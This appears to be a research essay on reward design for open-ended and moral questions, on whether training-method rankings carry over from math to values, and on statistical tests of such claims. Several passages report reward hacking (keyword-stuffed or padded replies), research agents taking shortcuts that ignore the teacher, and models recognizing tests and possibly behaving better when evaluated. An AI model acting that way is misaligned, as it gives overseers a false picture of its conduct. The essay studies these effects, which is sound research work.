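| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

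The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points, but showing the judge a reference answer without any rubric achieved 7.8 of those points. Some of the rest may come from using rubrics and the same judge model in both training and testing. In a separate experiment, rubric training on science prompts improved multiple-choice science scores by up to 7% relative to the plain rating, which is better evidence that the model learned more than what the judge scores highly.

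A rubric can also reward the wrong thing outright, as in the *ImpossibleRubrics* case of the probability that nobody could know.

### Rewards built from a reference reply

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* avoids using a judge during training. A language model picks out the key points of a reference reply and the keywords that express each one. A program then finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both the reference and the trained model's response, and divides its length by that of the longer keyword list. Short programs also check style, such as length and formatting, and the reward is the average of the keyword and style scores.

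If the reference has "budget, rent, savings" and the response has them in that order, the score for that point is 3/3. If the response repeats the three words three times, the longest shared sequence is still 3 words but the longer list has 9, so the score drops to 0.33. When the researchers removed this protection and simply counted how many keywords appeared, the model wrote very long replies to fit them all in, and its average on five tests of conversation and instruction following fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Removing the content reward altogether lowered the average to 18.1.

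With the protection in place, the method beat the alternatives on Qwen2.5-3B-Base. Training with a reward model reached 28.8 on the same tests, training with a rubric judge reached 28.3, and rewarding shared wording reached 23.8. Random rewards reached 11.0, barely above the untrained model's 9.6, so this model doesn't improve much under just any reward. Ordinary RLVR on math reached 22.6, which again suggests that math training supplies part of what a base model needs for conversation.

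The researchers checked whether copying references made the model's replies more alike, and found about as much variety of wording as with a reward model. But replies can vary in wording and still express the same opinion. If every reference on assisted dying defends the same position, the keywords will reflect that position too. The method accepts several references for a prompt and credits the closest match on each point, so a developer could include references that disagree. The main experiments didn't test this possibility, because GPT-4o-mini alone wrote the references.

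### Judging responses in pairs

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced absolute scores with comparisons for creative writing. The policy writes a group of responses, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. A judge model writes principles for the task, critiques each response alongside the reference, and scores both. A response gets a reward of 1 if it scores higher than the reference and −1 if it doesn't. If nearly all responses in a group win, or nearly all lose, the algorithm discards the group.

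Training Qwen3-32B-Base this way raised its score on WritingBench, a public test, from 6.89 to 8.29, and its score on the team's own test from 1.23 to 3.84. Training the same base model with a conventional reward model produced a higher WritingBench score, 8.87, even though its output had become largely unreadable. This second model scored 2.83 on the team's own test and padded its responses with an average of 417 units of self-justification, compared with 58 for the model trained on pairs.

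The pairwise judge has weaknesses of its own. An early version favored whichever response came second, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supplied its first training examples, favored the first about 60% of the time. Even after training, the judge agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% of creative-writing pairs and 54.8% of everyday ones, where guessing would get 50%. Low agreement can reflect disagreement among readers. When readers split 60/40, no judge can predict a randomly chosen reader's preference more than 60% of the time. But the conventional reward model agreed with human preferences on 64.7% and 62.8% of the same pairs, so the pairwise judge had room to improve.

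Human readers gave the method moderate support. They compared two models built from the same SFT model, one with pairwise training and the other with conventional rewards. The pairwise model won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage over the SFT model alone was much clearer, with 47 wins and 13 losses.

Pairwise judging makes the 60/40 problem worse if the judge picks the answer most people would pick. A then beats B every time, and an answer that 51% of people prefer gets the same reward as one that 99% prefer.

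### Does a rubric settle the disagreement or move it?

The case for rubrics is strongest when a request has many good answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that breaking quality into criteria lets us check responses to requests that have no verifiable answer. People who would write different letters of condolence can agree that a good one mentions the person who died and doesn't give advice. Criteria can even help with moral questions if they reward fair reasoning instead of a particular conclusion, as *MoReBench* tries to do. People can also read a rubric and object to a particular line, which they can't do with the parameters of a reward model.

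The opposing argument is that someone still has to choose the criteria and their weights. A rubric on assisted dying might give a weight of 1 to defending the patient's right to choose and 0.7 to warning of pressure on vulnerable people. A response that meets only the first criterion would earn 0.59, and one that meets only the second would earn 0.41. Swapping the weights would reverse the result. These rewards look much like the 60/40 example, but they come from one author's judgment, and GRPO would train on the difference as if one response were right and the other wrong. In Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments, a language model wrote the rubrics.

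The finding that human-written and model-written rubrics work about equally well offers little reassurance when people disagree about the right answer. It comes from medicine, where physicians share a large body of knowledge about what a good response contains. Two people who disagree about assisted dying could both write clear, checkable rubrics and use them to train models that behave in opposite ways.

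A rubric that rewards explaining both sides avoids some of this problem, and it may be the best available reward for training a model to give advice. It doesn't work when the model has to act. If a patient asks for help drafting a request to die, the model must either help or decline, and responding with a balanced summary amounts to declining.

Sorensen and colleagues propose making the choice of people explicit instead. A developer would model each member of a chosen jury separately, and then combine their ratings j₁ to jₙ with a formula such as

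$$W=\left(\frac{j_1^{p}+j_2^{p}+\dots+j_n^{p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When p is 1, this is the average rating, and as p falls far below zero it approaches the rating of the least satisfied juror. Suppose six of ten jurors rate a one-sided response at 1 and the other four rate it at 0.1, while all ten rate a balanced response at 0.6. The one-sided response has the higher average, 0.64 to 0.60, but its lowest rating is 0.1, compared with 0.6 for the balanced response. The developer's choice of p therefore determines which response the model learns to give, even though the jurors' ratings stay the same.

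I think the critics are right about moral disagreement and the defenders are right about most other open-ended requests.

A jury makes the contested choice visible, but it still relies on different people's ratings fitting on one scale. Many philosophers who believe in plural values deny that these values can be traded off at all, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that most machine learning is incompatible with that view.

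## Do conclusions about training methods carry over from math to values?

A developer who uses a rubric or a jury to reward answers to contested questions still needs an algorithm to train on that reward. Comparing algorithms takes the fewest resources on math, so a developer would like to find the best algorithm there and use it to teach values.

But a method can help in both domains without being the better choice in both, as these invented scores show.

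| | Math score | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 40 |
| Method A | 60 | 50 |
| Method B | 55 | 58 |

Suppose training methods A and B both raise scores on math and values, but A is better for math and B is better for values. The ranking depends on the difference between the two methods' gains, which is smaller than either gain and easier to reverse. For example, A might react strongly to small differences in reward, which helps with a verifier but not with a noisy reward model. A researcher who tried only A on values would see a 10-point gain and not learn that B was better.

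### Maximizing a reward or matching it

The most direct test is the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained models on moral dilemmas with algorithms developed mainly for math. Four of the five algorithms maximize reward: PPO, GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++, which standardizes rewards across a whole batch instead of within each group. The fifth, FlowRL, tries to match a distribution. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, give the policy this target:

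$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(b\,r(x,y))}{Z(x)}.$$

Here b controls how strongly the target favors high rewards, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) by listing every possible response, so a small network learns to estimate it. In its simplest form, training then reduces the squared error

$$\left(\log Z(x)+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-b\,r(x,y)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)^2,$$

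which is zero for every response only when the policy equals the target. Two equally good solutions that started out equally likely should stay equally likely. A pure reward maximizer has no reason to keep both.

The two families are closely related, because FlowRL's target is also the best policy for the ordinary KL-penalized objective when the penalty weight β is 1/b. Zhu and colleagues set b to 15, which corresponds to a β of about 0.07. Their full method also divides the log-probabilities by the length of the response. For responses of equal length, this changes the ideal policy in the same way as multiplying b by the length, so the ideal policy would almost always give the top-scoring response. Training evidently ends far from that policy, because FlowRL's solutions to contest problems were more varied than those of the other methods. Their diversity score, as judged by GPT-4o-mini,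 was nearly twice that of PPO's solutions.

### The results on moral dilemmas

Zhang and colleagues used dilemmas and expert-written criteria from *MoReBench*. Having GPT-5 grade every training response would have been too slow and expensive, so they had it grade responses from a variety of models, then fine-tuned a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate those grades. The judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on realistic dilemmas, but only 69% on a second set that required reasoning within a named theory such as utilitarianism.

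The reward is the weighted share of positive criteria a response meets minus the weighted share of possible faults it contains. A response that earns 6 of 8 positive points and has faults worth 1 of 4 negative points gets 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50.

The table sets the results, averaged over eight responses per dilemma, beside Zhu and colleagues' average accuracy on six math tests.

| Method | Math, Qwen2.5-7B | Realistic dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Realistic dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory dilemmas, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory dilemmas, Llama-3.1-8B |
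|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | Not tested | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

DAPO came first in all four comparisons on dilemmas, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis that FlowRL would have the advantage on ethics. Zhu and colleagues reported that FlowRL beat PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ on math, but they didn't test DAPO, so its wins on dilemmas don't reverse their ranking. FlowRL also beat PPO and GRPO in all four comparisons on dilemmas, so more of its advantage carried over than its losses to DAPO suggest.

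REINFORCE++ ranked last on math but beat both PPO and GRPO on every set of dilemmas. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the three methods scored within a point of one another on math, so their order could be chance. The gaps were much larger on a 32-billion-parameter model, where REINFORCE++ scored 27.1 on math, compared with 38.3 for GRPO and 43.3 for PPO. Nobody has repeated the dilemma experiment at that size.

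The results also give little support to the idea that the choice of family matters most. On realistic dilemmas, the reward maximizers trained from Qwen score from 0.52 to 0.67, and FlowRL falls within that range. DAPO also changes GRPO's clipping limits, which Zhu and colleagues list among the techniques that implicitly increase diversity. It is therefore not a pure example of its family, and its success may come partly from the diversity it was supposed to lack.

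Zhang and colleagues report no error bars for the dilemma scores and no human ratings of the responses. Human ratings would matter because the algorithm that increases reward most effectively may also be the best at finding responses the judge overrates.

### Could these scores have shown a benefit of diversity?

Suppose a dilemma has four possible responses that are equally likely before training, with rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The first two defend opposite conclusions equally well. With b set to 5, FlowRL's target gives the four responses probabilities of 0.42, 0.42, 0.15 and 0.01, for an average reward of 0.76. A maximizer that always gives the first response averages 0.80. FlowRL would therefore earn a lower average reward even though it kept both good conclusions, as its designers intended.

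Averaging the scores of eight responses doesn't help, because the expected average equals the expected score of one response. Detecting the difference would require counting how many distinct, defensible conclusions appear among the eight, or asking people with opposing moral views to rate them.

Diversity could still have raised the average indirectly, because a model that tries many approaches during training may discover better ones. Zhu and colleagues explain FlowRL's results on math this way. Zhang and colleagues' experiment fairly tested this indirect benefit, and FlowRL did not beat DAPO. The experiment did not test whether users are better off with a model that can express several views.

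Zhang and colleagues suggest that good moral answers may be less varied than good math solutions, which would explain their result. They took 500 high-reward responses to each of several questions, converted them to vectors that represent their meaning, and plotted them in two dimensions. In the six cases they show, math solutions formed several clusters and moral responses mostly formed one.

Similarity among high-scoring responses is weaker evidence than it seems that a moral question has only one good answer. Two responses that discuss the same people and considerations may be measured as similar even if they reach opposite conclusions. A rubric that rewards covering a fixed list of considerations will also make high-scoring responses resemble one another, however many good answers the question has.

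One of their examples suggests that the trained models did converge. A fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Zhang and colleagues compared two responses from each of three models, trained with FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six responses weighed the same two options and recommended some version of an honest, constructive review combined with a private message to the brand. If FlowRL's responses were no more varied than DAPO's on the other dilemmas too, the experiment did not compare a diverse model with a uniform one.

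### DPO and PPO on dialogue and code

An older dispute shows that one ranking can carry over while another reverses. It concerns Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Write d(y) for how far training has raised the log-probability of a response above its value in the reference model:

$$d(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

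For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y^{+})-d(y^{-})\,]\big),$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Minimizing this widens the gap between d(y⁺) and d(y⁻). The original method is offline, meaning that it uses a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO scores new responses throughout training.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO and DPO on dialogue and competitive programming, and PPO did better on both. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. On programming problems, the PPO model solved 22.4% and the DPO model solved none. DPO beat SFT only in dialogue, where it won 53% of comparisons and lost 16%. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the programming problems. The dialogue and programming models also differed in size, so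 the domain may not be the only reason DPO's advantage over SFT didn't carry over.

Xu and colleagues give an example of how DPO can go wrong. A reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. In the only training pair, the first response is preferred to the second. Any policy that never gives the second response satisfies DPO's objective, even one that gives the third 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty rules that policy out. On the programming problems, the DPO model did drift into writing meaningless fragments of code.

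The ranking can also depend on what is measured after the same training. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets. PPO led by an average of 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. It also led by 2.3 points on safety, but only because DPO did badly when trained on one of the datasets. On the other four, PPO trailed by an average of 0.2.

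Ivison and colleagues found a similar contrast when they enlarged PPO's reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters. The score on grade-school math rose from 53 to 58, while the average over all their tests rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Someone who looked only at the math score would have greatly overestimated how much the larger reward model helped overall.

Later work suggests that using fresh responses matters more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on math with a verifier and on chat with a reward model. Online DPO builds its training pairs from new responses that the current model writes at every step. GPT-4o judged the two chat tests.

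| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online training beat offline training on both math and open-ended requests, and online DPO and GRPO performed similarly on both. This is the best evidence here that a conclusion about training methods carries over from math, though it comes from one starting model. A more specific finding, about how often to update the model writing the responses, did not carry over. That model could go 100 steps without an update on math without losing accuracy, but Lanchantin and colleagues found that setting too unstable on chat and used gaps of 5 or 10 steps instead.

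### Rankings that change within math

A ranking of training algorithms is unlikely to carry over to values if it doesn't hold across math tests or models. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on grade-school math problems, using the same code for every algorithm. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT scored 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO, a variant of DPO, 38.7%. At 7 billion, the order reversed, with SimPO scoring 85.8%, DPO 83.9% and SFT 76.4%.

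Much of that reversal comes from formatting, because those scores count only answers in the expected format. Under a more flexible checker, SFT gains 3.9 points and SimPO loses 4.9, leaving them at about 80.3% and 80.9%. The larger model seems to have removed SFT's advantage without giving SimPO a large one.

Li also reports that the ranking of the 1.5-billion-parameter models changed on a harder math test, but the score differences on that test were too small to rank the methods reliably. The five methods were within 0.54 points of each other, and the standard error of a single score is about 0.63 points with 5,000 problems and accuracy near 27%.

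Small published differences between algorithms deserve similar caution. Li trained 20 variants of DPO, including the original, five times each. None of the others was significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of comparisons.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another line of research compares methods for training a strong model on a weaker model's judgments. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use this to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They measure the performance gap recovered:

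$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 70, the PGR is 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tried this with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Ordinary training on the teacher's labels often recovered more than half the gap on language tasks for the largest students. It recovered only about a tenth of the gap on predicting preferences, the task closest to values.

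The best remedy also differed by domain:

- **Language tasks.** Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher, raised the PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap between teacher and student.
- **Chess.** Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its teacher, improved the results. The same technique helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on preferences.
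- **Preferences.** First training the student to predict the text of the replies, without the preference labels, added roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

The chess results show why a method might fail to transfer. Small steps helped in chess because students recovered much less of the performance gap when the teacher was far weaker than the student. On the other tasks, a much weaker teacher didn't cause that drop, so small steps could do little to help.

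Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes using nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as agents to search for better methods. They worked on preferences between chat replies, with small Qwen models as teacher and student. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

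Anthropic then tried two of the agents' methods on judging whether math solutions and computer programs were correct. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The second scored 0.75 on math but made results on code worse. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the second method relies on what the student can already judge without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code. Testing the student on code before trying the method could have revealed this weakness.

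These results concern transfer from chat to math, and transfer from math to chat might have gone worse. Wen and colleagues avoided searching on math because the agents found shortcuts there. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. A search on math could have ranked this trick as the best method, even though it would be useless for judging which of two replies people prefer.

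One of the agents' methods also failed to transfer to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, even though the task was still chat. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78, so its failure is weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. In a later project, Anthropic had Claude train models directly against benchmarks for problems such as deception and sycophancy, so no method had to transfer from another domain.

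### Which conclusions carried over

| Conclusion | Found on | Tested on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowRL beats PPO and GRPO | Math | Moral dilemmas | Carried over on two models |
| Online training beats offline DPO | Math | Chat | Carried over on one model |
| PPO beats DPO | Code | Dialogue | Carried over |
| REINFORCE++ trails PPO and GRPO | Math | Moral dilemmas | Reversed |
| SFT beats DPO | Code | Dialogue | Reversed |
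| 100 steps between updates is safe | Math | Chat | Failed |
| Training through a series of models helps | Chess | Preferences | No benefit |

Reward models can also fail to carry over. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, do poorly outside math because they rely on signs of correctness specific to one domain. *ContextPRM* (2025) addresses this problem.

I would trust a conclusion from math more when the reason for it also applies to values. For example, training on fresh responses corrects the mistakes a model currently makes, whatever the subject. But the safe number of steps between updates depends on the reward and the training settings, so a developer will probably need to find it again for each new task.

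These experiments don't test several of the conclusions that developers might most want to apply to values. Dropping the KL penalty is often harmless on math, but none of the experiments tests whether it is harmless when the reward encodes a contested judgment. They also don't compare Dr. GRPO with GRPO on values, where GRPO's sensitivity to noisy rewards might matter more. Every comparison in the table scores responses against a single standard, so none can identify which algorithm best preserves a view held by 40% of people.

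## How can a claim of transfer be tested?

A useful test starts from a claim that could turn out to be false. A claim such as "math training improves moral advice" is almost impossible to refute with only one or two starting models, which is all that most comparisons so far have used, because its defenders can always point to some other model or kind of advice that fits.

### Stating the claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to specify the population, task, setting and AI system to which a finding should apply. To meet that standard, a researcher could claim that training open chat models of 3 to 15 billion parameters on math, with a verifier checking the final answers, improves their advice about family disputes, as judged by people on each side. The researcher could add that this training raises compliance with harmful requests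 by less than 2 percentage points.

The two parts of the claim need different statistical tests, because the part about advice covers only the direction of a change, while the part about harmful requests limits the size of one. The claim leaves out base models, which might improve just by learning to finish a reply.

Before any training, researchers should also write down which results would count against the claim. Either the advice would have to get worse, or the study would have to show that any improvement is too small to matter. Failing to detect an improvement isn't enough, since a small study could miss a real one.

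### Choosing cases that differ

Researchers can't train every chat model in that range, but they can use purposive variation, which means choosing cases that differ in the ways they expect to matter.

Egami and Hartman say in *Elements of External Validity* that this requires assuming the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest effects among the cases studied. Under that assumption, if all of those effects are positive, the target's effect is positive too. Researchers should therefore include cases where they expect a smaller effect than in the target and cases where they expect a larger one. One of their examples is an experiment in Zimbabwe on whether fear discourages dissent. The researcher couldn't ethically measure attendance at opposition meetings, so she measured a low-risk act, wearing a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan, and asked survey questions about hypothetical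 acts of varying risk.

For math training and family disputes, the choices might look like this.

| What varies | A larger gain seems likely | A smaller gain, or a loss, seems likely |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Little conversational training | Extensive conversational training |
| Reward | Checks each step of a solution | Checks only the final answer |
| Advice requested | How to share the care of a sick parent | Whether to forgive a brother |
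| Judge | An AI model that favors orderly arguments | People who side with one of the relatives |

Each added variation makes the assumption more credible but usually leaves less data for each case. Egami and Hartman advise putting credibility first. A small study might still use only one reward, the check on the final answer, and vary the other conditions, but its result would then apply only to that reward.

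The assumption can fail without any sign in the data. Five relatives of Qwen could all improve while an untested model with a different pretraining history would get worse. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is that experiments usually cover fewer sites than there are site traits that could alter the effect. Its method gives a range of possible effects under stated assumptions instead of a single prediction. The paper illustrates this by holding out one country at a time and computing that country's range from the others. Researchers could do the same with five starting models, predicting a range for each one's gain from the other four. If the ranges usually included both gains and losses, researchers would have little basis for predicting whether a sixth model would improve.

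### Counting the positive effects

Suppose the study trains five starting models and calculates a one-sided p-value for each, which is the probability of a gain at least as large as the observed one if the training didn't help. The results are 0.001, 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. Four are below 0.05, but that isn't enough to conclude that math training improved advice in four of the five models.

*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) explains why that count is invalid. Each test of a useless method has a 5% chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success is 23% with five independent tests and 99.4% with 100.

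The partial conjunction test, which Egami and Hartman adapt for questions of external validity, asks whether at least r of K effects are positive. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and calculate

$$\tilde p_{(r)}=\max\left(\tilde p_{(r-1)},\ (K-r+1)\,p_{(r)}\right),$$

starting from zero for r = 0.

| At least this many positive effects | Sorted p-value | Multiplier | Partial conjunction p-value |
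|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |

The row for three effects shows where the multipliers come from. If only two of the five effects were real, the other three p-values would be due to chance, and the third-smallest p-value overall could be no smaller than the smallest of those three. The test multiplies the third-smallest p-value by three because any of those three could be low by chance.

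At the 5% level, the results support at least two positive effects out of five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level of 0.5% for novel causal claims, and at that level the results narrowly support only one.

This version of the test remains valid however the p-values depend on one another, which matters here because all five models would answer the same questions and have the same raters. Egami and Hartman also give a version for independent results, based on Fisher's method of combining p-values. It would give a p-value of about 0.011 for at least three effects and so support an effect in a third model, but the results here would not be independent. Dror and colleagues also recommend the first, more cautious version when datasets may be related, as they usually are in language research.

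Two positive effects out of five don't establish that a new model would improve, because it might respond like the model with a p-value of 0.40. Researchers can use the range assumption to infer the direction of the target's effect only if they find positive effects in all five models. The multiplier for the last row is 1, so every p-value must be below 0.05, with no further correction.

A partial result can still show where a claim should be limited. Egami and Hartman reanalyzed survey experiments on how partisans assign credit and blame for the economy. Among supporters of the governing party, the test supported 8 of 12 predicted effects, and most of the unsupported ones were in Denmark rather than the United States.

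### Showing that safety did not fall

The claim's limit on harmful compliance needs a different test. Suppose a chat model is given the same 400 harmful requests before and after math training. Afterward, it complies with 24 that it used to refuse and refuses 16 that it used to comply with, so compliance rises by 2 points. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the rise isn't statistically significant. That doesn't show that training preserved the model's safety, because the 90% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6 points, and the true rise could be more than twice the observed one.

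An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the data must show that it is smaller. Researchers set the margin beforehand, say at 2 points, and run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise of at least 2 points and the other to rule out a fall of at least 2. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −2 and 2. The interval from the 400 requests extends beyond these limits. If the model had answered 4,000 requests, with 205 changing for the worse and 195 for the better, the interval would run from about −0.6 to 1.1, and the developer could say that any change was smaller than 2 points. A developer who cares only about a loss of safety needs only the test that rules out a rise.

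Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of test items:

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2.$$

Here m is the margin and d is the share of items on which the two versions of the model get different results. If d is 0.10 and m is 2 points, the study needs 1,546 requests for an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero. A 1-point margin requires four times as many. StrongREJECT has 313 requests, which is too few for either margin.

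Developers rarely meet this standard. Singh audited 16 published claims that compressing a model had left its quality essentially intact, and found that none had a margin set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a margin chosen afterward from the results rules out larger effects but doesn't show that the remaining ones are negligible. Deciding what is negligible requires a judgment about harm. Over a million harmful requests, a 2-point margin permits nearly 20,000 additional harmful answers.

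In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a 2-point equivalence margin before testing whether software that wraps a model in several steps changes its safety scores. One kind of software lowered the average score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. Another lowered it by 7.3 points, but individual models differed greatly. On the same questions about flattery, one model's score fell by 16.8 points and another's rose by 18.8. Those two changes average to a rise of only 1 point, so researchers should test equivalence separately for each model.

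Researchers should also test the model with its reasoning switched on and off. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even if three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its conduct worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A math-trained model could likewise pass an equivalence test with reasoning on and fail it with reasoning off, and a customer might turn reasoning off to save money.

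### The versions to compare

The study needs four versions of each starting model.

| Version | Training prompts | Reward | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | None | Measures the total change |
| Math | Math problems | 1 for a correct answer | Provides the training in the claim |
| Random | The same math problems | 1 or 0 by chance | Isolates what the answer key adds |
| Advice | Disputes not used in the tests | Rubric scores | Shows whether the tests can detect better advice |

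The three trained versions should use the same amount of computation, including what is used to write responses. The random version keeps the prompts and changes the reward. Yin and colleagues did this when they crossed prompts with rewards, and OpenAI did it when it rewarded helpfulness on its trait-training conversations. If the math and random versions improve equally, the improvement didn't come from rewarding correct answers.

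The advice version also checks whether the tests can detect an improvement. If even direct training on advice fails to raise the ratings, the tests may be too insensitive to detect an effect from math training. Kaplan calibrated his tests similarly, by inducing known amounts of bad conduct and checking how much he could detect. He also compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Both checks take little compute compared with the training.

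Each kind of training needs several runs with different random seeds. In Singh's experiment, changing only the random sample of text used to calibrate two compression methods reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons. More test questions can't replace these runs. Reworded questions add even less than new ones, because a model's answers to different wordings of the same question are related. For each of two kinds of conduct, Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six wordings per question, and treated them as 30 independent items, not 180.

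The tests should exclude the training domain. For example, settling a dispute over an inheritance may require arithmetic, so better advice about it could reflect better math. The advice version should train on different kinds of dispute from those in the tests. Otherwise, its success may reflect familiarity with the subject.

### Raters who disagree

For a question such as whether an elderly father should move into a care home, researchers could recruit people who favor the move and people who oppose it, and record their views before showing them any replies. These raters would then compare replies from the math and random versions, without knowing which is which, and say which reply treats their side more fairly.

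The average approval over all raters can rise even when approval falls in one group. If approval rises by 5 points among the 70% who favor the move and falls by 5 points among the 30% who oppose it, the average rises by 2 points. The claim requires improvement in both groups, so the p-value for each starting model should be the larger of the two groups' p-values. The five resulting values then go into the partial conjunction test, which counts the models whose advice improved for both groups.

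Some raters will decline to judge painful subjects, and Guerdan and colleagues warn that these refusals can bias the remaining ratings. Their method corrects for this bias if the recorded traits of raters and content explain who drops out. It can also estimate group averages and the spread of ratings, which a study of disagreement needs as much as the overall average.

### Cost, biased judges and models that recognize tests

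Five starting models, three kinds of training and five seeds make 75 training runs. Yin and colleagues report about 20 to 27 GPU-hours for each of their runs, most of which used a 4-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the study would take about 1,500 to 2,025 GPU-hours, and more with larger models.

Human ratings may be the greater expense. If six people compare the math and random versions on 200 disputes for every starting model and seed, they make 30,000 comparisons, which take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. Giving each seed a different 40 disputes cuts this to 200 hours but makes the results less precise. An AI judge could rate the rest, with the human ratings used to correct its errors. A group that can't afford 200 hours of rating could begin with one starting model and limit its claim to that model.

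AI judges have biases, but Kaplan argues that many of them cancel when two versions of a model are compared. If a judge overrates every reply by the same amount, the difference between the versions' scores stays the same. Biases don't cancel when training changes how often replies have the trait that biases the judge. If a judge gives long replies 5 extra points and training raises the share of long replies by 40 percentage points, the trained model gains an average of 2 points for length alone. Researchers can look for this by having people rate a random sample of replies from every version, not just the best one, and by using a second judge from another developer.

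Researchers should also commit to a version of the AI judge and a scoring rule before seeing any results. Gringras found that replacing his AI judge with a search for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

Test recognition is harder to deal with. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each closed-source developer did best. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

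Comparing two versions of a model doesn't necessarily remove this problem, because training can change how a model reasons about tests. Li and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about its evaluation after reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. The math-trained version might therefore do better than the version without math training partly because it reasons more about being graded.

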